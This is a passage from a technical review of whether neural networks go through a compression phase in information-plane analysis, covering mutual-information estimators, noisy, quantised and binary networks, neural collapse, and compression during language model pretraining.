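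L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, had a clearer effect. With it, ReLU networks compressed strongly late in training, and a larger penalty drew the layers closer together on the information plane. Test accuracy kept rising at the point where unregularised networks usually start to overfit. The 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues stated without qualification that ReLU shows no compression phase, but the 2019 version limits this claim to "standard training procedures", which leaves room for compression under L2 regularisation.

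Adaptive bins remove the artefact in the one-unit example. With four bins, the tanh unit always has two inputs in each bin, so the estimate is 2 bits at every weight. But in a layer with several units, the estimate still depends on their relative scale. Suppose two linear units each receive their own independent input with the same eight values, so the inputs carry 6 bits in total. If the units have the same scale, each spreads over all four bins and the estimate is 4 bits. If one unit's scale shrinks to a tenth of the other's, its values occupy only the two middle bins and the other unit's values occupy only the two outer bins. The estimate falls to 2 bits, although multiplying the smaller unit's values by ten would undo the change.

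L2 regularisation may cause some real loss of information. Geiger suggests that the penalty can make many ReLU units inactive, and a unit that outputs zero for every input carries no information. Geiger also cites a study that used a neural network as the estimator and found compression only when training included a weight penalty. That estimator added a fixed amount of noise, though, so smaller activations alone would have lowered its estimate.

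Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation between compression in the hidden layers and accuracy, which agrees with their critics' conclusion about generalisation. They did find a correlation in the output layer, where a softmax function turns scores into class probabilities. This is unsurprising, because as a network becomes confident, its outputs cluster around one pattern per class.

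### The hashing estimator

Noshad and colleagues used a different estimator, EDGE, which is fast enough for large samples. It shifts each coordinate by a random amount, divides by a width ε and rounds down. A second, random step assigns the rounded vectors to a limited number of buckets. EDGE then counts how often an input and its activation vector land in each pair of buckets, and turns the counts into an estimate of mutual information. Finally, it combines the estimates for several values of ε, with weights chosen to cancel the largest errors.

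Noshad and colleagues applied EDGE to a network with the layer sizes that Saxe and colleagues had used on MNIST and averaged over 20 sets of starting weights. All the hidden layers compressed to some degree with both tanh and ReLU. A second fully connected ReLU network also compressed. They concluded that the earlier kernel estimates were too loose, noting that the upper bound was sometimes twice the lower bound.

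EDGE's mean squared error is proven to shrink in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, but the proof does not cover this use. The proof assumes a limit on how much more likely an input and an activation are to occur together than if they were independent. No such limit exists for continuous inputs and a deterministic network, because each input has exactly one activation vector. In Noshad and colleagues' own simulation, the error shrank more slowly with sample size when they reduced the noise between two variables. This hints at the difficulty, since a deterministic network has no noise.

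The rounding step is also a form of binning, so activations that move closer together are more likely to share a bucket. The two studies differed in their optimiser as well as their estimator. Noshad and colleagues trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, while Saxe and colleagues used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Geiger cites a study in which the choice of optimiser affected how much the output layer compressed. A fair comparison of the estimators would apply both to the same saved activations.

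### Matrix-based Rényi entropy

Binning and kernel density estimation work poorly in layers with many units. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, used a method that avoids estimating a probability distribution. For a batch of N inputs, it builds a matrix of similarities between their activations,

Aᵢⱼ = (1/N) exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/σ²),

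where σ, the kernel width, sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this matrix add up to 1, and the method takes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ as the entropy. This is the limiting case of a family of entropies named after Alfréd Rényi. To get mutual information, it adds the entropies for the input and the layer and subtracts a joint entropy, which it computes from the product of their two matrices, entry by entry.

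The entropy is log₂ N if all N activation vectors are far apart, and log₂ K if they form K tight, well-separated clusters of equal size. The formula has the same form as the logarithm of effective rank, with the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix in place of variance shares. The method therefore measures geometry by construction, even though its result is plotted as I(X;T).

Wickstrøm and colleagues found fitting followed by compression in a small fully connected network on MNIST, with both ReLU and tanh. They then studied VGG16, a much larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Several layers compressed on training images, but only the output layer visibly did so on test images. This suggests that the network was grouping training images of the same class more than it was discarding detail about images in general.

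Wickstrøm and colleagues also examined when early stopping, a common way to avoid overfitting, would have ended training. In the small network, stopping after five checks without improvement on held-out data would have ended training before several layers compressed. They suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting, the opposite of its role in the original theory. But they averaged only five runs of the small network and two of VGG16.

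The estimate depends heavily on the kernel width. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the width separately for each layer to make the similarity matrix match the class labels as closely as possible, which makes the estimate especially sensitive to clustering by class. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used the same kind of entropy with a standard rule of thumb for the width. Geiger reports that the image classifier in that paper showed no compression, even though its sigmoid units saturate at both ends, so saturation does not guarantee a falling estimate. The networks in the two papers also differed, so the width may not fully explain the different results.

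### What the replies establish

| Estimator | Study | Tanh or sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bins over the activation range | Saxe and colleagues | Compression | None in hidden layers |
| Kernel density, fixed noise | Saxe and colleagues | Compression | None in hidden layers |
| Nearest neighbours | Saxe and colleagues | Compression in several layers | None |
| Equal bins over the input to tanh | Saxe and colleagues | None in most layers | Not applicable |
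| Adaptive bins | Chelombiev and colleagues | Strong compression | None on average; strong with L2 regularisation |
| EDGE | Noshad and colleagues | Some in all hidden layers | Some in all hidden layers |
| Matrix-based Rényi, width fitted to labels | Wickstrøm and colleagues | Compression in a small network | Compression in a small network; in VGG16, mostly on training data |
| Matrix-based Rényi, rule-of-thumb width | Yu and colleagues | None with sigmoid | No result in Geiger's review |

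The replies show that non-saturating activation functions can also produce a falling estimate. ReLU networks can do so, especially with L2 regularisation, and some other non-saturating functions do so without it. Saturation explains the original tanh result well, but it is one of several causes.

Every estimator in the table responds to distances between activations, so geometric compression alone can lower its estimate. The results therefore do not show that the networks lose information about their inputs. For tanh networks, the full-precision measurement is consistent with only a small loss of information. For ReLU networks, a larger loss is possible, but none of these methods can distinguish it from a change in geometry.

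Some of the findings therefore only seem to conflict. Geiger argues that two information planes can contradict each other only if they come from the same estimator, because different estimators measure different things under the same name. Saxe and colleagues can be right that ReLU activations spread out relative to fixed bins, while Wickstrøm and colleagues can also be right that the activations cluster by class relative to a width fitted to the labels.

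Estimates of I(T;Y), which is always finite in classification, can also be badly wrong. Geiger cites a network that classified 96.93% of MNIST digits correctly, although kernel density estimation found only about 1 bit of information about the label in its last layer. Fano's inequality implies that a layer supporting this accuracy must have about 3 bits. The likely causes are badly chosen noise or too little data, and either could also distort estimates of I(X;T).

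A falling estimate of I(X;T) can still be useful evidence about geometry if the researcher knows which changes in distance affect the estimator. Measuring distances within and between classes, or effective rank, would show those changes more directly. Testing whether training removes information requires networks whose own noise or limited precision, as in quantised or binary networks, makes I(X;T) finite.

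## What networks with finite information show

Adding noise inside a network, or limiting each unit to a few possible values, makes I(X;T) finite and allows it to change during training. The network itself then loses information, because each layer receives only the noisy or rounded output of the previous layer.

### Noisy networks and clustering

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and measurement. A little noise hardly affects performance. On MNIST, a network made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1 and 2,200 with β = 0.5.

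They illustrate the effect on information with a single tanh unit, four inputs and β = 0.01. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. As the weight w grows during training, the bias stays near −2.3w, so the unit's output before noise is tanh(w(x − 2.3)). If the inputs are equally likely, the information is as follows.

| Weight | Output for −3 | Output for −1 | Output for 1 | Output for 3 | Distinguishable groups | I(X;T) |
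|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| w = 0.5 | −0.990 | −0.929 | −0.572 | 0.336 | 4 | about 2 bits |
| w = 1 | −1.000 | −0.997 | −0.862 | 0.604 | 3 | about 1.5 bits |
| w = 3 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.999 | 0.970 | 2 | about 0.81 bits |

Information rises as the four outputs separate, then falls in two steps as inputs from the same class become too close to distinguish through the noise. With more noise (a larger β), the three inputs from the same class would never separate, and information would only rise as the two classes moved apart. So although I(X;T) has a true value in a noisy network, whether it falls depends on the amount of noise.

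The same thing happened in the tanh network from the 2017 experiment, with β = 0.005. Information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28, while the activations spread out. From around epoch 80, the information fell as the activations formed clusters, mostly of inputs from the same class. Saturation then pushed these clusters into opposite corners of the layer's range. With β = 0.01, the clusters still formed but the information barely fell.

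To test whether clustering caused the fall, Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents most units from saturating. The tight clusters disappeared, and so did the compression, apart from small early fluctuations. Clustering can also happen without saturation. A linear version of the network compressed because it projected the inputs into fewer dimensions and grouped them there. The ReLU version showed almost no compression. Many of its activations gathered at zero, but others spread out along the unlimited positive side and offset the loss of information.

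In all these networks, the entropy of the binned activations rose and fell with the true information. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies of deterministic networks measured clustering.

Their estimator has a proven error bound, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer. One plot required four billion samples under the bound, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference. For a convolutional network on MNIST, they compared distances between representations instead. After one epoch, the two fully connected layers already placed images of the same class clearly closer together than images of different classes. Clustering therefore began during fitting, although the binned entropy of most individual units in the first of those layers kept falling slowly until training ended at epoch 128.

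### Neural collapse

Clustering by class can go much further if training continues after a classifier has learned its training data. Papyan, Han and Donoho studied three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets and named the result neural collapse (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020). In the last layer before the output, the representations of training images converged on the mean for their class. The class means became equally long and spread as far apart as possible. The output weights for each class lined up with its mean, so the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

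With C equally common classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, the means therefore end up about 96° apart. The remaining variance divides equally among C − 1 directions, so the effective rank for ten classes would be 9 however wide the layer is.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect this geometry to the information plane. They divide all representations by the length of the longest one, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If V is the average squared distance between a representation and its class mean, they prove that

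I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V/2σ².

The left-hand side is the information about the input that is not needed to determine the label, measured in nats (1 nat ≈ 1.44 bits). With V = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 1 nat, and halving V halves it. With the same V and σ = 0.01, the bound is 100 nats, or 144 bits, which is far more than the 16 bits that are enough to identify one of 60,000 images. The bound is therefore informative only when the clusters are tight compared with the noise.

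Sakamoto and Sato also explain why collapse can come late. For a network that meets certain conditions, the training time that guarantees a good fit is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The time that guarantees collapse is proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guarantee of collapse therefore takes 100 times as long as the guarantee of a good fit when weight decay is 0.01. In their experiments on MNIST, stronger weight decay made both the collapse and the fall in estimated excess information happen sooner. Some of the information estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, but a second measure of dependence showed the same trend.

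These results suggest a plausible mechanism for the compression phase in the last layer of a classifier, but they do not show that the same thing happens with new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 image classifier showed neural collapse on its training images but not on test images.

Collapse could also make some concepts harder to find. If the representations of spaniels and terriers all moved to exactly the same "dog" point, no probe on that layer could tell them apart.

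### Quantised networks

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, objected that noisy networks differ from the deterministic ones people use. They instead trained quantised networks, which round each activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values. They then counted the activation patterns produced by all 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task, which gives exact values for H(T) and therefore for I(X;T).

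In results averaged over 50 runs, the output layer went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase in both the tanh and ReLU networks. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer also compressed, while information in the earlier layers stayed high and nearly constant. No hidden layer of the ReLU networks compressed. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the 2017 results were "not artifacts of binning" but that the critics were also right, because some networks have no compression phase in their hidden layers.

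Their first conclusion applies to fewer layers than the 2017 plot suggested. Saturation remains the likely cause of compression in the tanh networks, but the rounding now happens inside the network, so later layers cannot recover the information it removes.

The amount of compression also depends on the chosen precision. The networks lost almost no information at 32 bits and more at 4 bits. At 4 bits, their information planes resembled the binned ones, but the networks fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse bins ignore distinctions that a network needs.

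On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues trained a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 2. The hidden layers compressed slightly around epoch 1,500, and the network reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but the measured information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training. These layers may have lost no information, or the dataset may have been too small to reveal a loss.

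### How much data the estimate needs

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, show why sample size matters even when information is finite. The usual estimate of H(T) counts how often each activation pattern t occurs among N inputs:

Ĥ(T) = −Σ (nₜ/N) log₂(nₜ/N).

If every input produces a different pattern, each count is 1 and the estimate reaches its maximum, log₂ N. With 1,000 inputs the maximum is 9.97 bits, so a layer of 20 units that behave like independent fair coins would appear to have about 10 bits of entropy instead of 20. Its true entropy could fall by several bits during training while the plotted value hardly changed.

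The number of possible patterns, k, doubles with each binary unit. According to statistical theory, N must grow at least as fast as k²/(log k)² for this estimate to be reliable. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors, 7 units (128 patterns) need about 330 inputs, 8 units need about 1,000 and 10 units need about 10,500. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore set limits of 7 units for the roughly 800 validation inputs of the 2017 task and 10 units for the 10,000 test images of MNIST. In their simulation with 1,000 samples, the estimate started to be too low at around 7 or 8 units.

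These limits cast doubt on some earlier results. One study of binary networks measured 20-unit layers, with about a million possible patterns, using at most 60,000 images. In an 8-bit quantised network, a layer of only 8 units has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns. The limits don't affect Lorenzen and colleagues' result for the 2017 task, because they used every possible input, but their MNIST results are less certain.

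### Binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 designs, for 3,000 epochs on the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each unit in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. This step function has no useful gradient, so during training they passed the gradient through unchanged when the unit's input was between −1 and 1, and blocked it otherwise.

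They measured compression by comparing the highest estimate of I(X;T) during training with the average over the last 50 epochs:

compression factor = (maximum − final average) / maximum.

A layer that peaked at 8 bits and ended at 6 would have a compression factor of 25%. Every group of experiments showed some compression, and a large majority of experiments had a factor of at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase compression on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10, but its effect on the other two datasets was less clear. In one MNIST network, the information in the last hidden layer fell to slightly more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits within the first hundred epochs, which suggests that the layer used little more than one binary pattern per digit. *Compression Through Time* (Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger, 2026) describes this kind of compression as a discrete counterpart of neural collapse.

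These networks lose information, but they do not reproduce the 2017 sequence of fitting followed by compression. I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch in all the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot. Random weights already give different inputs different binary patterns, so I(X;T) starts high. On CIFAR-10, one network compressed early, before its information about the label had risen much. The compression factor does not capture the order of fitting and compression, and it can be positive even if I(X;T) rises again near the end of training.

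Geiger describes an earlier experiment with the opposite result. The network's binary units switched on at random, with probabilities set by their inputs, so the information could be calculated exactly. I(X;T) started low and rose throughout training, even when the training objective rewarded compression. With small weights, such units switch on about half the time whatever the input, which would explain the low start. Whether I(X;T) rises or falls therefore depends partly on how much information the untrained network passes on.

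### Reconstructing the input

Larger networks need a test that avoids these estimators. One option is to train a decoder, a separate model that reconstructs the input from a layer's output. If its reconstructions get worse as the network trains, the layer has made some detail about the input harder to recover.

In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023) studied small VGG and ResNet image classifiers with ReLU units, as well as a linear classifier. They trained a new decoder for each classifier at iterations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Near the output, the reconstruction error stayed almost constant at first, then fell, then rose. Near the input, the phases were too faint to notice.

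They prove that the error falls and then rises in a simplified linear model where some examples have strong features and others weak ones. The classifier first becomes confident about the strong examples, so its outputs indicate how strong an example is, and the decoder improves. Later the classifier becomes confident about the weak examples too, so the outputs for both kinds converge and the decoder can no longer distinguish them. This late rise in error resembles the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues observed, and it occurs in networks without saturating hidden units.

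Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied larger classifiers, including nine trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. For each convolutional layer, they tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the small patch that the layer takes as input, measured by R², the share of the patch's variance recovered. They compared the results for trained weights with those for random weights.

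Training lowered the average recoverability across layers in 10 of 13 models. The changes ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and four of the ten decreases were no larger than 0.01, which is within the decoder's sensitivity. The net change may be small because training has opposing effects. When single properties of the trained weights were copied onto random ones, the directions that trained filters respond to mostly raised recoverability, while the filters' unequal strengths and sparse activity lowered it.

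The study compares trained networks with random ones, so it cannot show a compression phase during training. Recoverability also differs from mutual information, because it gives more weight to the directions in which the input varies most. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated both quantities exactly for Gaussian patches and noisy filters, using statistics from ResNet-18. In three of the four layers, trained filters carried less information than random ones (206 bits against 261 in one case), but in two of those three, they allowed better reconstruction when the noise was low.

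### What remains of the original theory

The 2017 account claimed that training includes a separate compression phase, that gradient noise causes it and that it helps networks generalise.

Some networks do have a compression phase, most reliably in the output layer and the layers just before it. It occurs even when information is finite and measured exactly, so it is not just an estimation error. But it is not a general second stage of training. Hidden ReLU layers often lack it, binary networks can compress from the start, and Geiger notes that information in noisy networks may rise and fall several times.

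None of the finite-information studies isolated the effect of gradient noise, so they don't support the claim about it. The most direct test is still Saxe and colleagues' experiment with full-batch gradients, which counts against the claim. Changing the constraints on the weights altered compression in several of the newer studies. Sakamoto and Sato's proof of late collapse also uses full gradients and relies on weight decay.

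The claim about generalisation has the weakest support. In Goldfeld and colleagues' tanh network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two layers were compressing. With the orthonormality penalty, the network did not compress, its test loss did not rise, and it was slightly more accurate (98% against 97%).

Nothnagel and Geiger tested whether compression is linked to accuracy by correlating the final I(X;T) with validation accuracy across runs with different settings and starting weights. A negative correlation means that runs with more compressed representations tended to have better accuracy.

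| Dataset | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | +0.55 | +0.50 |
| MNIST | +0.78 | −0.76 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.86 | −0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.49 | −0.64 |

Of the 17 correlations from layers within the reliable range, ten were significantly positive and four significantly negative. The signs are mixed partly because a representation can compress by losing either irrelevant detail or information the task needs. In a small CIFAR-10 network, increasing weight decay first raised accuracy and then lowered it, so the sign of the correlation can depend on which weight decay strengths researchers try.

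Some evidence does link neural collapse with better test accuracy. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed. Sakamoto and Sato trained networks on MNIST with initial weights eight times larger than usual, a setting that produces grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. In their networks, this late rise happened as the classes collapsed. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance, including on new tasks.

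Kopp and colleagues' experiments suggest that the training loss can encourage more compression than accuracy requires. When they adjusted binary representations directly, as if the earlier layers could produce any pattern, each class ended up with a single pattern. Adding a penalty for separating representations that had started close together preserved more entropy without necessarily reducing accuracy. In their small recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time, higher average entropy across steps was associated with better test accuracy in five of eight comparisons, and the other three showed no significant link. Kopp and colleagues suggest that compression may help a network with spare capacity but hurt one that needs all its capacity for the task.

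## Compression during language model pretraining

Most of the networks in the experiments above learned small classification tasks by training on the same examples many times. A language model in pretraining predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and it often trains on each text only once. Researchers can't count activation patterns exactly at this scale, so they have used effective rank and a softened form of binning. The two measures give different results about which models compress.

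### Three phases of effective rank

Li and colleagues measured effective rank at saved checkpoints of two open model families, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion). They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and took the last layer's representation of each text's final token, which the model uses to predict the next token.

They also measured how quickly the variance falls off across directions. When directions are ranked by variance, the variance of the i-th direction is roughly proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth, so a rising α is another sign of compression.

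The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank of the representations went through three phases. In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still increasing, the representations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. An OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from this period produced repetitive text unrelated to its context. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrated in the dominant directions again and effective rank fell.

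The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and did not depend on the number of texts, their length or the dataset. OLMo-2 7B's representations expanded and compressed again late in its training run of about 4 trillion tokens, so a late checkpoint is not necessarily from a compression phase.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found that effective rank rose and then fell in a 254-million-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens, at different times in different layers. They also trained a version on formal logical derivations before any natural language. This version had a lower effective rank late in training and averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, against 77.3% for the ordinary model. However, the logic training changed most of the starting weights, so the lower rank may have accompanied the improvement without causing it. Each condition also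 had only one full run.

### When the phases change in Pythia

Li and colleagues plot the phases as curves but do not give the training steps at which Pythia changes phase. Other studies give more precise timing for the early changes. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025).

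*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B using 96 long documents. For each document, Song and colleagues measured how many directions its token representations varied in, and how far their average lay from that of the other documents. Between steps 256 and 512 (about 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, within the first 0.4% of training), the share of deep-layer representations in the region typical of trained models jumped from almost zero to the vast majority. They also saw the number of directions fall and then rise over training, and compare this with the early fall and rise in effective rank.

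*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked the output matrix, which turns the final representation into a score for every token. The matrix's ten main directions moved fastest in the interval ending at step 256 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and in the interval ending at step 512 in Pythia-6.9B. A period of reorganisation followed between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 1 to 3.2 billion tokens.

Pythia's early reorganisation therefore seems to fall mostly within about the first 1% of training. These dates are only a guide to the effective-rank phases, because neither study used Li and colleagues' measure. They also do not show when the later compression happened, and its start varied between layers in Cheng and colleagues' model.

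### Memorisation and question answering

Li and colleagues compared the phases with how closely the Pythia models followed short phrases in their training data. They used an ∞-gram model as the reference, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this run was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the Pythia model and the ∞-gram model assign to the answers.

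In five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the memorisation score rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short-range statistics while their representations expand, and learn to use longer contexts while they compress.

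The timing fits this account, but rare facts could take longer to learn however the representations change. Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank was between −0.64 and −0.89. Any two quantities that drift in one direction for much of training will correlate. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". A stronger test would be to change effective rank during training while keeping the data the same, and measure whether accuracy also changed.

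They did intervene on finished models, by removing directions from the representations and measuring SciQ accuracy again.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

With only their ten highest-variance directions, the models did no better on SciQ than guessing, which would score 0.25 because each question has four options. With those ten removed, they performed almost as well as before. The models therefore rely on lower-variance directions for this task. Even when effective rank is low, these directions can carry information, and a probe could still find a concept there.

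### A toy model of the three phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a much simpler network. One matrix turns each input into a d-dimensional representation, and a second turns that representation into a score for each possible token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct token.

The network first learns to separate the common tokens. As its predictions of those tokens become more confident, the representations spread out and effective rank rises. The network separates the rare tokens last, when no spare dimensions remain. It therefore reuses existing directions, mainly the dominant one, and effective rank falls.

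This compression occurs only when some tokens are more common than others, the representation has too few dimensions for the number of tokens, and the loss is cross-entropy. When all tokens were equally common, effective rank only rose. It also only rose when the representation had three dimensions for four tokens, which is enough to place all four at equal distances from one another. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, effective rank rose and then levelled off, and when token frequencies were unequal, the network learned only the most common tokens.

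The mathematical argument concerns the singular values σᵢ, whose squares are proportional to the variance along each direction. Under gradient descent, and up to sign,

dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ,

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ measures how closely the current prediction errors line up with direction i. Li and colleagues take this to mean that training favours directions that are already large.

But growth in proportion to size does not by itself cause compression. If two singular values of 3 and 1 both double, the variance shares stay at 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank stays at 1.38. The effective rank falls only if gᵢ is also larger for the dominant direction. This happens in the simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes that learning from one example never changes the output for another, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

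Ordinary language models meet all three conditions, so these conditions are a plausible cause of compression that involves neither gradient noise nor saturating activation functions. Li and colleagues removed the conditions only in the toy network, so their results don't show whether a language model trained without one of them would also fail to compress.

### The soft-entropy estimator

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, returned to the information plane. Ordinary binning needs too much memory for large models, so they used a softer version that Conklin had developed earlier.

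1. Scale each representation to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Compute the cosine between the representation and each reference point, divide by a constant ε called the temperature, and apply a softmax. The result is 100 weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the nearest reference points.
4. Average the weights over all tokens, compute the entropy of the average, and divide by log 100 to get a number between 0 and 1.
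5. Repeat step 4 separately for each value of the label X, such as each word in the vocabulary. Average these entropies, weighted by how common each value is, and subtract the result from the overall entropy.

The difference, averaged over layers, is the estimate of I(X;T).

Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common words. If the representations of "cat" always get weights (0.9, 0.1) and those of "dog" always get (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each word's weights have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimate is the difference, 0.53 bits. With weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the estimate would be 0.12 bits, although the two words would still be perfectly distinguishable.

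The temperature plays a role similar to that of bin width. Conklin and colleagues set it to about 1/√(2d ln 100) for a representation with d dimensions. Cosines between random vectors shrink in magnitude as d grows, and this temperature cancels the effect, so models of different widths can be compared.

In the simplest version, X is the current token and Y is the next one. Other versions use the last two, three or four tokens as X and the same number of following tokens as Y. Using whole contexts is impractical because most occur only once. Conklin and colleagues define "optimality" as I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which equals 1 when all the information the representation T keeps about X is also information about Y.

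### Trajectories on the information plane

Conklin and colleagues tracked OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 web texts. In the 7B model, information about both input and output rose at first. As the training loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady, so the model moved towards an optimality of 1. With three or four tokens of context, both quantities fell. The 32B model also expanded and then compressed.

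The 1B model expanded too, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain number of parameters to compress complex data. Their results for other model families complicate this, because Pythia-1.4B compressed while the larger Pythia-6.9B was still expanding late in training. They suggest that the 6.9B model had seen too little data. The ratio of training tokens to parameters is a rough way to compare the models.

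| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | about 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia-1.4B | about 210 | Compressed |
| OLMo2 7B | about 570 | Compressed |
| OLMo2 1B | about 4,000 | Drifted away from the optimum |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 6,500 | Compressed somewhat, but stayed far from the optimum |

In these five models, compression was clearest at intermediate ratios of training data to model size. This fits both of Conklin and colleagues' explanations for weaker compression: too little training at low ratios and too much data for the model's size at high ratios. But the model families also differ in data and training methods, and five models are too few to separate these causes.

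These models were trained with ordinary objectives, which do not directly reward compression. *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2025) reports fitting and then compression in language models during fine-tuning. But its training objective rewards information about the input at first and gradually shifts the reward to information about the label, so its curves cannot show that compression happens spontaneously.

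### Whether the objections to binning still apply

Saxe and colleagues had shown that a binned estimate can change merely because activations grow or shrink relative to the bins. Soft entropy avoids this problem because it discards vector length, so multiplying every representation by the same number does not affect it. However, the estimator also misses any information carried by length. Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that length mostly reflects how common a word is.

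Other reversible changes also affect the estimate. For example, the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are only 16° apart. This addition would lower the soft-entropy estimate even though it loses no information, since subtracting (3, 3) would undo it. Effective rank would stay the same because its calculation starts by subtracting the mean.

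The true I(X;T) is finite here because X is a token from a fixed vocabulary. As in the 2017 task, though, it probably hardly changes during training, because two different texts almost never produce identical representations. As with ordinary binning, a falling estimate means that representations of different tokens have become harder to tell apart at the chosen resolution.

The estimates also appear too low to be the true amount of token information. The highest value in any of the finished models was 0.15, or about 1 bit after multiplying by log₂ 100. Identifying one of 50,000 equally common tokens takes 15.6 bits. Real tokens vary in frequency, so identifying one takes fewer bits on average, but still far more than 1. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that linear probes can identify the current token from a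 model's early layers with high accuracy. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to measure the true entropy, only to compare models on the same data.

The optimum is also approximate. I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) if the representation depends on X alone. But when X is only the current token, the representation also depends on earlier tokens, which can help predict the next one, so the ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) could in principle exceed 1. An optimality near 1 is therefore weaker evidence of ideal compression than it would be if 1 were a strict maximum.

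Despite these objections, the change in geometry is consistent. The 7B model's trajectory kept its shape with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with instruction data and exam questions instead of web text.

### Why the two measures disagree

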